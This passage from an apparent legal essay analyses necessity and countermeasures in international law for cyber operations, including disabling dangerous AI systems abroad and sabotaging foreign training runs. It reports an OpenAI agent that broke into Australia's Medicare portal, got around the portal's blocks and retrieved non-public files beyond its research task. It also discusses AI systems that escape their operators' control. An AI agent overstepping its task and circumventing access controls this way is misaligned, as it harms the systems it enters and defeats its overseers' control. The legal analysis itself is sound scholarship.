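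The next condition is that the act must not *seriously impair an essential interest* of the state whose rights it breaches, or of the international community. This protects patients in A as well as in B, for instance if, as Lahmann imagines, the attackers route their operation through a hospital's server in A. Deleting only the malicious program, as Japan intends to do, makes harm to the hospital's patients less likely.

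Schaller doubts that this condition is firmly part of customary law. The older cases on necessity concerned threats to a state's survival, and the parties did not weigh one state's interests against another's. In 1832, for example, British legal advisers considered whether Portugal could take British-owned property to supply its troops. They asked how badly Portugal needed the property but did not consider the harm to the owners or to Britain. But without such a limit, a state could plead necessity for shutting down another state's hospital to save its own, and few governments would want to defend that.

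Finally, the state must not have *contributed to the situation* substantially. If a hospital ignored a security update for months, the other side can argue that this condition is not met. Hacking back may also make the condition harder to meet, although Lahmann raises this problem in a different context. To break into foreign servers, agencies collect flaws in widely used software and keep them secret from the companies that could fix them. The longer a flaw stays secret, the more likely criminals are to find it too. If B's hospital is attacked through a flaw that B's own cyber agency knew about and kept for later use, B's contribution may be too large for it to plead necessity.

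### Rare success and routine use

The panel may have been too optimistic in calling necessity easier to invoke, because Article 25 sets demanding conditions. Lahmann thinks that most pleas fail because the state had other options. He cites the Danube case, the International Court's 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, a 1999 judgment of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, and two arbitrations over Argentina's financial crisis.

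These cases are only a rough guide to a cyber emergency. Hungary had years to look for other ways to protect Budapest's drinking water, and a government managing a financial crisis nearly always has some choice of policy, but a cyberattack on a hospital may leave only minutes to respond. No court has tested the plea on a cyber operation, however, and in 2017 Schaller knew of no state that had invoked it for one.

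Schaller is more worried that states will use necessity too readily. A state can invoke it to justify hacking into a country that has done nothing wrong, and the state invoking it makes the first judgment about the danger. Crawford placed the plea at the "outer edge of the tolerance of international law". Schaller fears that governments will use necessity as a pretext and that conflicts will escalate in cyberspace, where states often misread each other's operations.

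Lahmann's objection applies even to governments acting in good faith. Necessity is meant for unforeseen emergencies, but serious cyber attacks happen regularly, and the technology makes them permanently difficult to trace. If states plead necessity each time, the exception gradually replaces the rule, and no government can predict when others will respect its territory. On this view the Swiss and Japanese laws are a warning sign, because both governments evidently expect the emergencies for which they have set up procedures.

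However, a state can have a permanent procedure for these operations without claiming that necessity always excuses them. The Japanese law requires officials to justify each operation to an independent commission, which may well prevent some bad ones. But the commission and the foreign minister whom the police consult are both Japanese, so neither represents the country where the server is. That country may learn of the operation only when the server's administrator does.

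### A treaty for cyber emergencies

After the *Torrey Canyon* ran aground, governments recognised that other tankers would too, and that the response should not be left to the general law of necessity. In 1969 they adopted a convention on intervention on the high seas in cases of oil pollution, which set out when a coastal state could act and what it had to do first. Lahmann proposes a similar treaty for cyber attacks.

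Under his proposal, the treaty would define which attacks and infrastructure it covered. A state that wanted to disable a foreign server would first tell the server's operator and the government of the country hosting it, so that they could stop the attack themselves. The state could go ahead if they were unable or unwilling to do so, or immediately in extremely urgent cases. It would have to consider anyone whom the operation would foreseeably and directly harm. States that kept software flaws secret would need a legal process for deciding which ones to disclose.

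The treaty's most useful feature would be to let a state act on the danger during an attack without first proving who was responsible. The state would have to justify its decision afterwards before a court, an arbitrator or a fact-finding body, and pay compensation if it had disabled an uninvolved system or acted disproportionately.

Lahmann tests the idea on the attacks that flooded Estonian websites in 2007. Estonia found that much of the traffic came from servers in Russia and asked the Russian authorities to stop it, but they ignored the request. Under the proposed treaty, Estonia could then have interrupted the traffic on Russian territory, without proving that Russia had ordered the attacks and without trying to influence Russia.

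The example also shows the proposal's main weakness. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and a government that ignores requests for help has little reason to agree in advance that others may enter its networks. Lahmann acknowledges that states have been sceptical of an independent body to attribute attacks, and that clear rules might make hacking back more common. Schaller, who also takes the 1969 convention as a model, suggests starting with a political code of conduct on consultation, information sharing and points of contact. Such a code would be easier to achieve than a treaty, but it would not excuse a breach.

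### Serious harm that is not a grave peril

The plea of necessity may allow a state to stop a catastrophe directly whichever reading of Article 49 is correct, so the dispute over that article is less important, though it still matters for lesser harms. The table compares an attack that endangers patients with one that only disables a hospital's billing system. In both cases, disabling the server would otherwise be unlawful, and the country where it is located has not failed to exercise due diligence.

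| Attack on B's hospital | Necessity | Countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Endangers patients, culprit unknown | Available if B has no other way to stop it | Unavailable |
| Endangers patients, A proved responsible | Available if B has no other way to stop it | Available, but on the inducement reading B must be pressing A |
| Disables billing, culprit unknown | Unavailable | Unavailable |
| Disables billing, A proved responsible | Unavailable | Available, but on the inducement reading B must be pressing A |

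The dispute matters most in the last row. A's agency is plainly in breach and the hospital may be losing a lot of money, but the patients are safe and staff can send out bills on paper. Most hostile cyber operations probably do this kind of damage, or less. B's only excuse for disabling the server is that this is a countermeasure, so what B may do depends on which reading of Article 49 is correct.

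The same is true of the 40,000 patients' records that A's agency copied. Publishing them would distress many people but would not halt the health service, so B would struggle to show a grave peril. It would also be hard for B to show that deleting them was the only way to protect the patients, since the agency may have other copies.

B can often satisfy the inducement reading by making a demand and offering to restore the server, but sometimes a demand would defeat the operation. Suppose B discovers a slow theft of business secrets and wants to stop it without revealing how much it knows about A's network. If B tells A why the server failed, the agency will move to another server that B has not found. If B says nothing, it is not pressing A to do anything, and the theft is not grave enough for a plea of necessity, so only the direct-action reading would excuse the shutdown.

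## Disabling a dangerous AI system abroad

An AI system can disrupt computers abroad without anyone telling it to. In June 2026 an American company's AI system broke into an Australian government website, apparently without anyone at the company or in the United States government intending it. Countermeasures are poorly suited to such accidents, because a state may take them only against another state that has breached an obligation.

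### The Medicare intrusion

The system was an AI agent, a program that carries out a task by itself, for example by searching websites and running code. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had set it to research public spending on medicine. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

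The harm was slight. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, still found the incident unacceptable, pointing out that the portal had blocked some of the agent's requests and the agent had got around the blocks.

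OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, but the company did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address for public tip-offs. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, noticed the email a day later. Prime Minister Albanese's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. Albanese made the incident public on 24 September and said that Australia had expressed its "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Within a week, OpenAI had apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent future attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

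Since then Australia has turned to its own law. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish the review. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* describes plans for a regulator that could evaluate AI models and impose significant penalties, with legislation to follow in 2027. Albanese spoke of mandatory reporting by AI companies, but the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is only to "consider" it. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no new duty.

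Officials are also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to prevent serious misconduct by their AI systems. OpenAI is unlikely to face charges. The federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

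### Why the United States was not responsible

Australia could have taken countermeasures only against the United States, not against OpenAI, and only if the United States had breached an obligation to Australia. An intrusion by an American company's agent does not establish such a breach.

States are not responsible for everything that companies on their territory do. *Sovereignty, Intervention, and Autonomous Cyber Capabilities* explains that a cyber operation is attributable to a state if one of its organs conducts it, or if a private group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Cory Alpert writes in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* that there is no suggestion that either Washington or OpenAI ordered the intrusion into the Medicare portal. The United States may regulate OpenAI or buy its products, but neither amounts to directing an agent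 to enter the portal.

The other possible basis is a lack of due diligence. The United States could hardly have stopped the intrusion in June, since OpenAI says it learned of the intrusion only in August. By then there was probably nothing left to stop, because OpenAI found no sign that the agent had kept its access to the portal. Due diligence also covers only serious harm, and Australia's deputy prime minister considers this harm relatively minor.

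The agent's conduct may not have been unlawful even if an American intelligence agency had carried it out. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) divides governments by what they think violates sovereignty in cyberspace. For France and the African Union, unauthorised access is enough. Most Western governments look for physical damage, a loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions. Reading statistics files probably involves none of these.

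The United States could be responsible for a future incident even if no American official ordered it. Suppose Australia detected an AI agent inside a hospital network, traced it to a company in California and asked Washington for help while the agent was still active. If Washington ignored the request, it would be in the same position as a host state that ignores requests to stop criminals' servers. A host state is probably not in breach just because it knows that AI agents sometimes break into other people's computers.

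The Partnership on AI, which works on AI policy, would extend the duty further. In Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, it says international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow companies to develop and deploy agents on their territory, and it includes harm from malfunctions in that duty. On that view, a host state might breach its duty by leaving a reckless company unregulated, even if nobody had warned it about a particular attack. Schmitt and Watts's objection to a duty to monitor networks is weaker here, because regulating a few large AI companies is easier than monitoring a whole country's internet traffic.

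### An AI system that disrupts hospitals

The Medicare intrusion was over before Australia knew about it. Suppose instead that an AI system running in a data centre in State H is still disrupting hospitals in State V. V's cyber agency can suspend the system remotely. This would leave the computers and the trained model undamaged, so V could later let the system resume.

We assume that the suspension would breach V's duty to respect H's sovereignty but would not amount to a use of force. The assumption about sovereignty is reasonable even on the view of most Western governments, because a suspended system has lost its functionality. On that view, a government that suspended the system in response to a mere intrusion, like the one in Australia, could therefore be the only one to have violated sovereignty.

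V's legal position depends on who runs the system and whether H can stop it.

| Situation in H | Has H committed a breach? | Suspension on the inducement reading | Suspension on the direct-action reading | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government runs the system | Probably | A countermeasure if V uses it to press H to comply | A countermeasure | Available if patients are in grave danger and V has no other way to protect them |
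| A private firm runs it and H refuses to act | Yes, if due diligence binds H | A countermeasure if V uses it to press H to act | A countermeasure | Available on the same conditions |
| H tries to stop it but cannot | Probably not, if a private firm runs it | Not a countermeasure | Not a countermeasure | Available on the same conditions, and V's best argument if H does not consent |
| The system is still in training and has harmed no one | No, unless a treaty forbids the training | Not a countermeasure | Not a countermeasure | Very unlikely, because the peril is rarely imminent |

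#### H's government runs the system

Suppose H's health ministry told the system to collect medical statistics, but the system began disrupting V's hospitals without instructions. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, rejects the excuse that an AI system acted on its own. He points out that under the Articles on State Responsibility, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs even when they exceed their authority. He argues that a state that chooses to deploy AI in cyber operations also takes responsibility for the reasonably foreseeable consequences.

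His comparison with officials who exceed their authority is imperfect, because an AI system is not an official. The same result follows more simply from the fact that the ministry, an organ of H, chose to run the system and connect it to the internet.

It is harder to say whether H must have foreseen the disruption. Marques thinks that only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation by an outsider might break the causal link between the state's conduct and the harm. The Partnership on AI is more doubtful that states will be held responsible for agents' unpredictable actions. The answer depends on which obligation H is said to have breached. A state can probably violate another's sovereignty by accident, but unlawful intervention is much harder to commit by accident because it requires coercion, and nobody in H wanted anything from V. In any case, once V has told the ministry what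 the system is doing, H can no longer claim to be surprised by the disruption, and a decision to keep the system running is deliberate.

If H can switch the system off, V can satisfy the inducement reading fairly easily by suspending the system, telling H why, and promising to let it resume once H has ensured that it will not harm the hospitals. The attackers in the earlier examples might replace a rented server within an hour, but a government cannot replace an advanced AI system that quickly, so the loss gives H a strong reason to comply.

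If the ministry has lost control of the system and cannot switch it off, H is still in breach, because its own organ started the disruption. As with malicious software that an agency can no longer recall, only the direct-action reading lets V end the harm itself. The choice between the readings matters most in this situation, because H is responsible for the harm and only V can end it.

Even if H cannot stop the system, it can consent to V's doing so, and a state that consents to an act on its territory cannot then complain that the act violated its sovereignty. V could therefore take some other countermeasure, such as withholding a loan repayment, to induce H to consent. This may take too long to help the hospitals, and a proud or suspicious government could keep the harm going by refusing.

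#### A private firm runs it and H refuses to act

Suppose instead that a private firm runs the system for customers around the world. V identifies the firm and asks H to make it suspend the system. H has the legal power to do so but replies that it does not interfere in private business.

If H is bound by a duty of due diligence, it has breached that duty by knowingly letting the disruption continue. On the direct-action reading, this breach allows V to suspend the AI system.

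The inducement reading is easier to satisfy here than when the target is a criminals' server. V has no objection to the firm's ordinary business, so it can credibly offer to lift the suspension once H has made the firm fix the problem. H probably also cares about the firm, which may employ thousands of people, pay a lot of tax and supply the government with AI systems.

V faces a difficult choice about how much of the system to suspend. It might stop only the copy that is disrupting the hospitals. That would spare the firm's other customers and be easy to defend as proportionate, but it would put little pressure on H's government. Suspending the whole service would put far more pressure on H, but would also cut off doctors, engineers and schoolchildren who depend on it. The inducement reading thus gives V a reason to cause more disruption than it needs to protect its patients. On the direct-action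 reading, V can choose the narrow suspension without showing that it will influence anyone.

A defender of the inducement reading could answer that V may suspend the single copy and threaten to suspend more. H would then feel pressure from the prospect of further measures, as it would if V announced that it would disable every replacement server. This answer works if V makes its demand openly and the threat itself is proportionate. It does not cover a case where V quietly suspends one copy and intends to do nothing more.

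#### H tries to stop it but cannot

Suppose the firm has lost control of its system. H's officials order a shutdown within an hour of V's request and send engineers to the data centre, but the system keeps running. V's agency can suspend the system in a way that H cannot.

Pressing H to act is useless, because H is already doing all it can. The direct-action reading would let V end the harm without H's cooperation, but only if H owed cessation or reparation for a breach. H has met its duty of due diligence by taking every reasonable step, so the suspension is not a countermeasure under either reading.

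The direct-action reading therefore helps less with runaway AI than it first appears to. It covers a system that H's own ministry has released and can no longer control, but not a private firm's system that H is honestly trying to stop, even though V's patients may be in equal danger in both cases.

V could look for an earlier breach by H, such as allowing the firm to run the system untested despite repeated warnings that it was unsafe. If the wider duty of care that the Partnership on AI describes exists, H might be responsible for that failure even though it responded well to the emergency. Under the direct-action reading, V might then be entitled to suspend the system on the ground that H's failure caused the disruption and is still causing it. But V would have to prove what H should have required of the firm, and it is unlikely to be able to do so while the hospitals are still under attack.

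It would be simpler for V to ask H for permission to suspend the system. A government that is trying to stop the system has good reason to accept help, and V needs no excuse if H consents. If H refuses, it becomes harder to say that H has taken every reasonable step, because it has rejected a feasible way to stop the harm. H may have legitimate reasons to refuse, such as a fear that V will steal the model. But if V offers safeguards and H still refuses while patients are dying, H may well be in breach, and V can then rely on countermeasures.

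Necessity remains important if H does not answer in time, or if V has no time to ask. But if V's hospitals installed the system and gave it access to their records, V might have to disconnect it at home before acting abroad. V must also consider what else the system does, because suspending it could be impossible to justify if H's own hospitals use it to monitor patients in intensive care.

#### Copies in a third state

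An AI system can run as many identical copies in different places. Suppose H's government runs the system and is clearly in breach, but half of the copies disrupting V's hospitals are in a data centre in State T, which has done nothing wrong and did not know they were there.

On both readings, H's breach does not excuse a breach of V's separate duty to respect T's sovereignty. V can ask T to suspend the copies or to consent to V suspending them. If T refuses without good reason, it may breach its own duty of due diligence and become a proper target for countermeasures. V could also plead necessity, but it would have to meet the conditions separately for T.

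This problem is worse if the copies in T can restart the copies in H, because V may then have to suspend them all at the same time. A lawful measure in one country would be useless without a measure in the other that needs a different legal excuse. Governments planning for such emergencies would be wise to arrange consent beforehand with the countries that host large data centres.

### Stopping a system before it harms anyone

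In the last situation, H is training a powerful new AI system that has not harmed anyone. V fears that H will use it as a weapon or lose control of it.

Training an AI system does not generally breach an obligation to other states, so V has no basis for a countermeasure, even if its fears are justified. Pressure could work well in practice, since H can stop the training, but H has no duty to do so. Reading the law to allow direct action does not help V either, because there is no wrongful act for V to end.

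A system in training may still be connected to the outside world. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion by reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, and the agent involved was internal. If the system in H gets into V's hospitals during a training run, it is no longer harmless, even though H has not released it. V's position would then depend on who was running the system and how H responded.

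The answer could also change if H had promised V by treaty not to train systems above a certain level of capability, because the training itself would be a breach. V could then respond before the system harmed anyone, and its response would easily fit the inducement reading, because H could comply by halting the training run. Such a treaty would help V much more than a broader interpretation of "induce" would.

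Without a treaty, V would have to rely on necessity. Its best argument is the last-opportunity test in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, because a finished system might be copied to other countries or become too capable for V to suspend. But V must also show that the danger is real, and before a system is fully trained, experts often disagree about what it will be able to do. V's case would be stronger if an earlier system of the same design had already attacked hospitals and H was training the next one without changes, though even then the harm might not be certain enough.

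#### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some strategists think states will sabotage such projects whether or not the law allows it. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang set out this view in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect the great powers to compete to build superintelligence, AI that vastly outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The first state to build it might dominate its rivals, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone.

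Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that rivals would sabotage the project before either outcome, by covert cyber attacks if possible and by bombing data centres if necessary. Each state knows this and so has a reason not to bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his colleagues call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

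The proposal's resemblance to the inducement reading is superficial. Both rely on influencing another government's decisions, but a state training an AI system generally has no duty of cessation or reparation to comply with. The threat also comes before any wrongful act, so the limits on deterrent and anticipatory countermeasures rule it out.

If deterrence fails and V sabotages the training run, the sabotage looks more like a direct measure, because V ends the project itself without needing H to act. But the direct-action reading lets an injured state bring about only what the responsible state already owes it, and H does not owe it to V to end the project. Prevention is therefore as hard to fit within Article 49 as deterrence is, even on the broadest reading of "induce".

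To justify bombing a data centre, V would have to claim self-defence, and training an AI system is not an armed attack.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang defend the proposal on strategic grounds, not legal ones. They argue that states that fear for their survival will act to protect themselves, so it is better to stabilise the resulting stand-off than to pretend it does not exist. They suggest that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, develop cyber capabilities as an alternative to bombing, and build data centres far from cities. They also want states to distinguish dangerous projects from acceptable uses of AI, so that ordinary systems do not become targets.

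These suggestions might well reduce the harm from sabotage, but they do not give states a legal excuse for it. A prediction that states will break a rule is not evidence that the rule permits them to. The prediction would become relevant to customary law only if states began to openly claim a right to sabotage dangerous AI projects and other states accepted the claim. The argument from survival is closest to a plea of necessity, but that plea would require a particular, imminent danger, and a standing policy of sabotaging any rival's bid for dominance is much broader.

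#### The argument that sabotage needs no excuse

Lawyers have suggested a different defence that does not rely on countermeasures. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen summarise their study of whether the United States could lawfully slow China's AI development with cyber operations that corrupt, or deny access to, the data used to train AI systems. They say they do not advocate such operations.

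Corn and Jensen accept that China's AI development gives the United States almost no basis for claiming self-defence, because it is extremely unlikely to amount to an actual or imminent armed attack. They also accept that in most cases it is not a prohibited intervention, though they note that if it were, the United States could perhaps respond with countermeasures. They would therefore probably agree that V cannot take countermeasures against mere training.

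They argue, however, that no rule of international law prohibits cyber sabotage as such. An operation that corrupts data is unlikely to be a use of force. It would be a prohibited intervention only if it coerced China on a matter China is entitled to decide for itself, and they think a carefully designed operation might avoid this. Such an operation would not need to be justified as a countermeasure, so the meaning of Article 49 would not matter.

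Corn and Jensen's examples of peacetime sabotage by states include Germany's destruction of munitions in New York harbour in 1916, before the United States entered the First World War, and a Cold War operation in which the United States supplied the Soviet Union with faulty software. These cases show that states have long practised sabotage, but not that they consider it lawful. Writing about cyber espionage, Kurosaki draws on the International Court's Nicaragua judgment to argue that a state that breaks a rule and denies having done so leaves the rule intact. A claim to be acting lawfully would weaken the rule, but states that sabotage one another rarely make that claim.

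The legal argument also depends on governments' views of sovereignty, which Corn and Jensen's summary does not discuss as a separate rule. France and the African Union hold that entering a foreign system to corrupt its data is unlawful whatever the effects. Most Western governments hold that it depends on the effects, and Kurosaki shows that these can be hard to assess. A corrupted AI model may appear to work normally for months. Arguably, it lost functionality as soon as someone tampered with it, but nobody could prove this until the fault appeared.

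Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards the strict view, partly because governments now treat AI systems as national security assets that need protection. By January 2026, according to an index he cites, countries had launched nearly 130 initiatives to build AI free of foreign control. His prediction may be too confident, because the United States and the United Kingdom have been reluctant to accept such a rule. If he is right, though, a state will almost always need a legal excuse to sabotage a foreign AI project or to remotely suspend a system that is attacking hospitals.

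The defence from the Lieber study is also difficult to combine with mutual assured AI malfunction. Corn and Jensen say sabotage may be coercive if the United States means to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative. Deterrence works only if the other government knows about the threat and changes its plans because of it. The more openly V tells H to abandon its AI project or see it fail, the more clearly V is trying to dictate H's choice. V might avoid that by sabotaging the project secretly and demanding nothing, but a secret operation deters no one. Stopping H from developing AI at all could also still deprive H of a protected prerogative.

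V's rivals could use the same argument. If corrupting H's training data breaches no obligation, then H may do the same to V, and V will have no right to answer with countermeasures. Kurosaki thinks this is a particular problem for the United States, which wants to protect its own AI systems but has avoided saying that entering foreign computers violates sovereignty. If a foreign state secretly copied or corrupted an American model, Washington could impose sanctions or expel diplomats, but it would have no clear basis for countermeasures.

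If the sabotage breaches an obligation and V has no excuse, H becomes the injured state. V must stop the operation and compensate H for the damage, which could be very expensive for a large training run. H may take countermeasures until V does so, and these can easily satisfy the inducement reading because V is able to comply.
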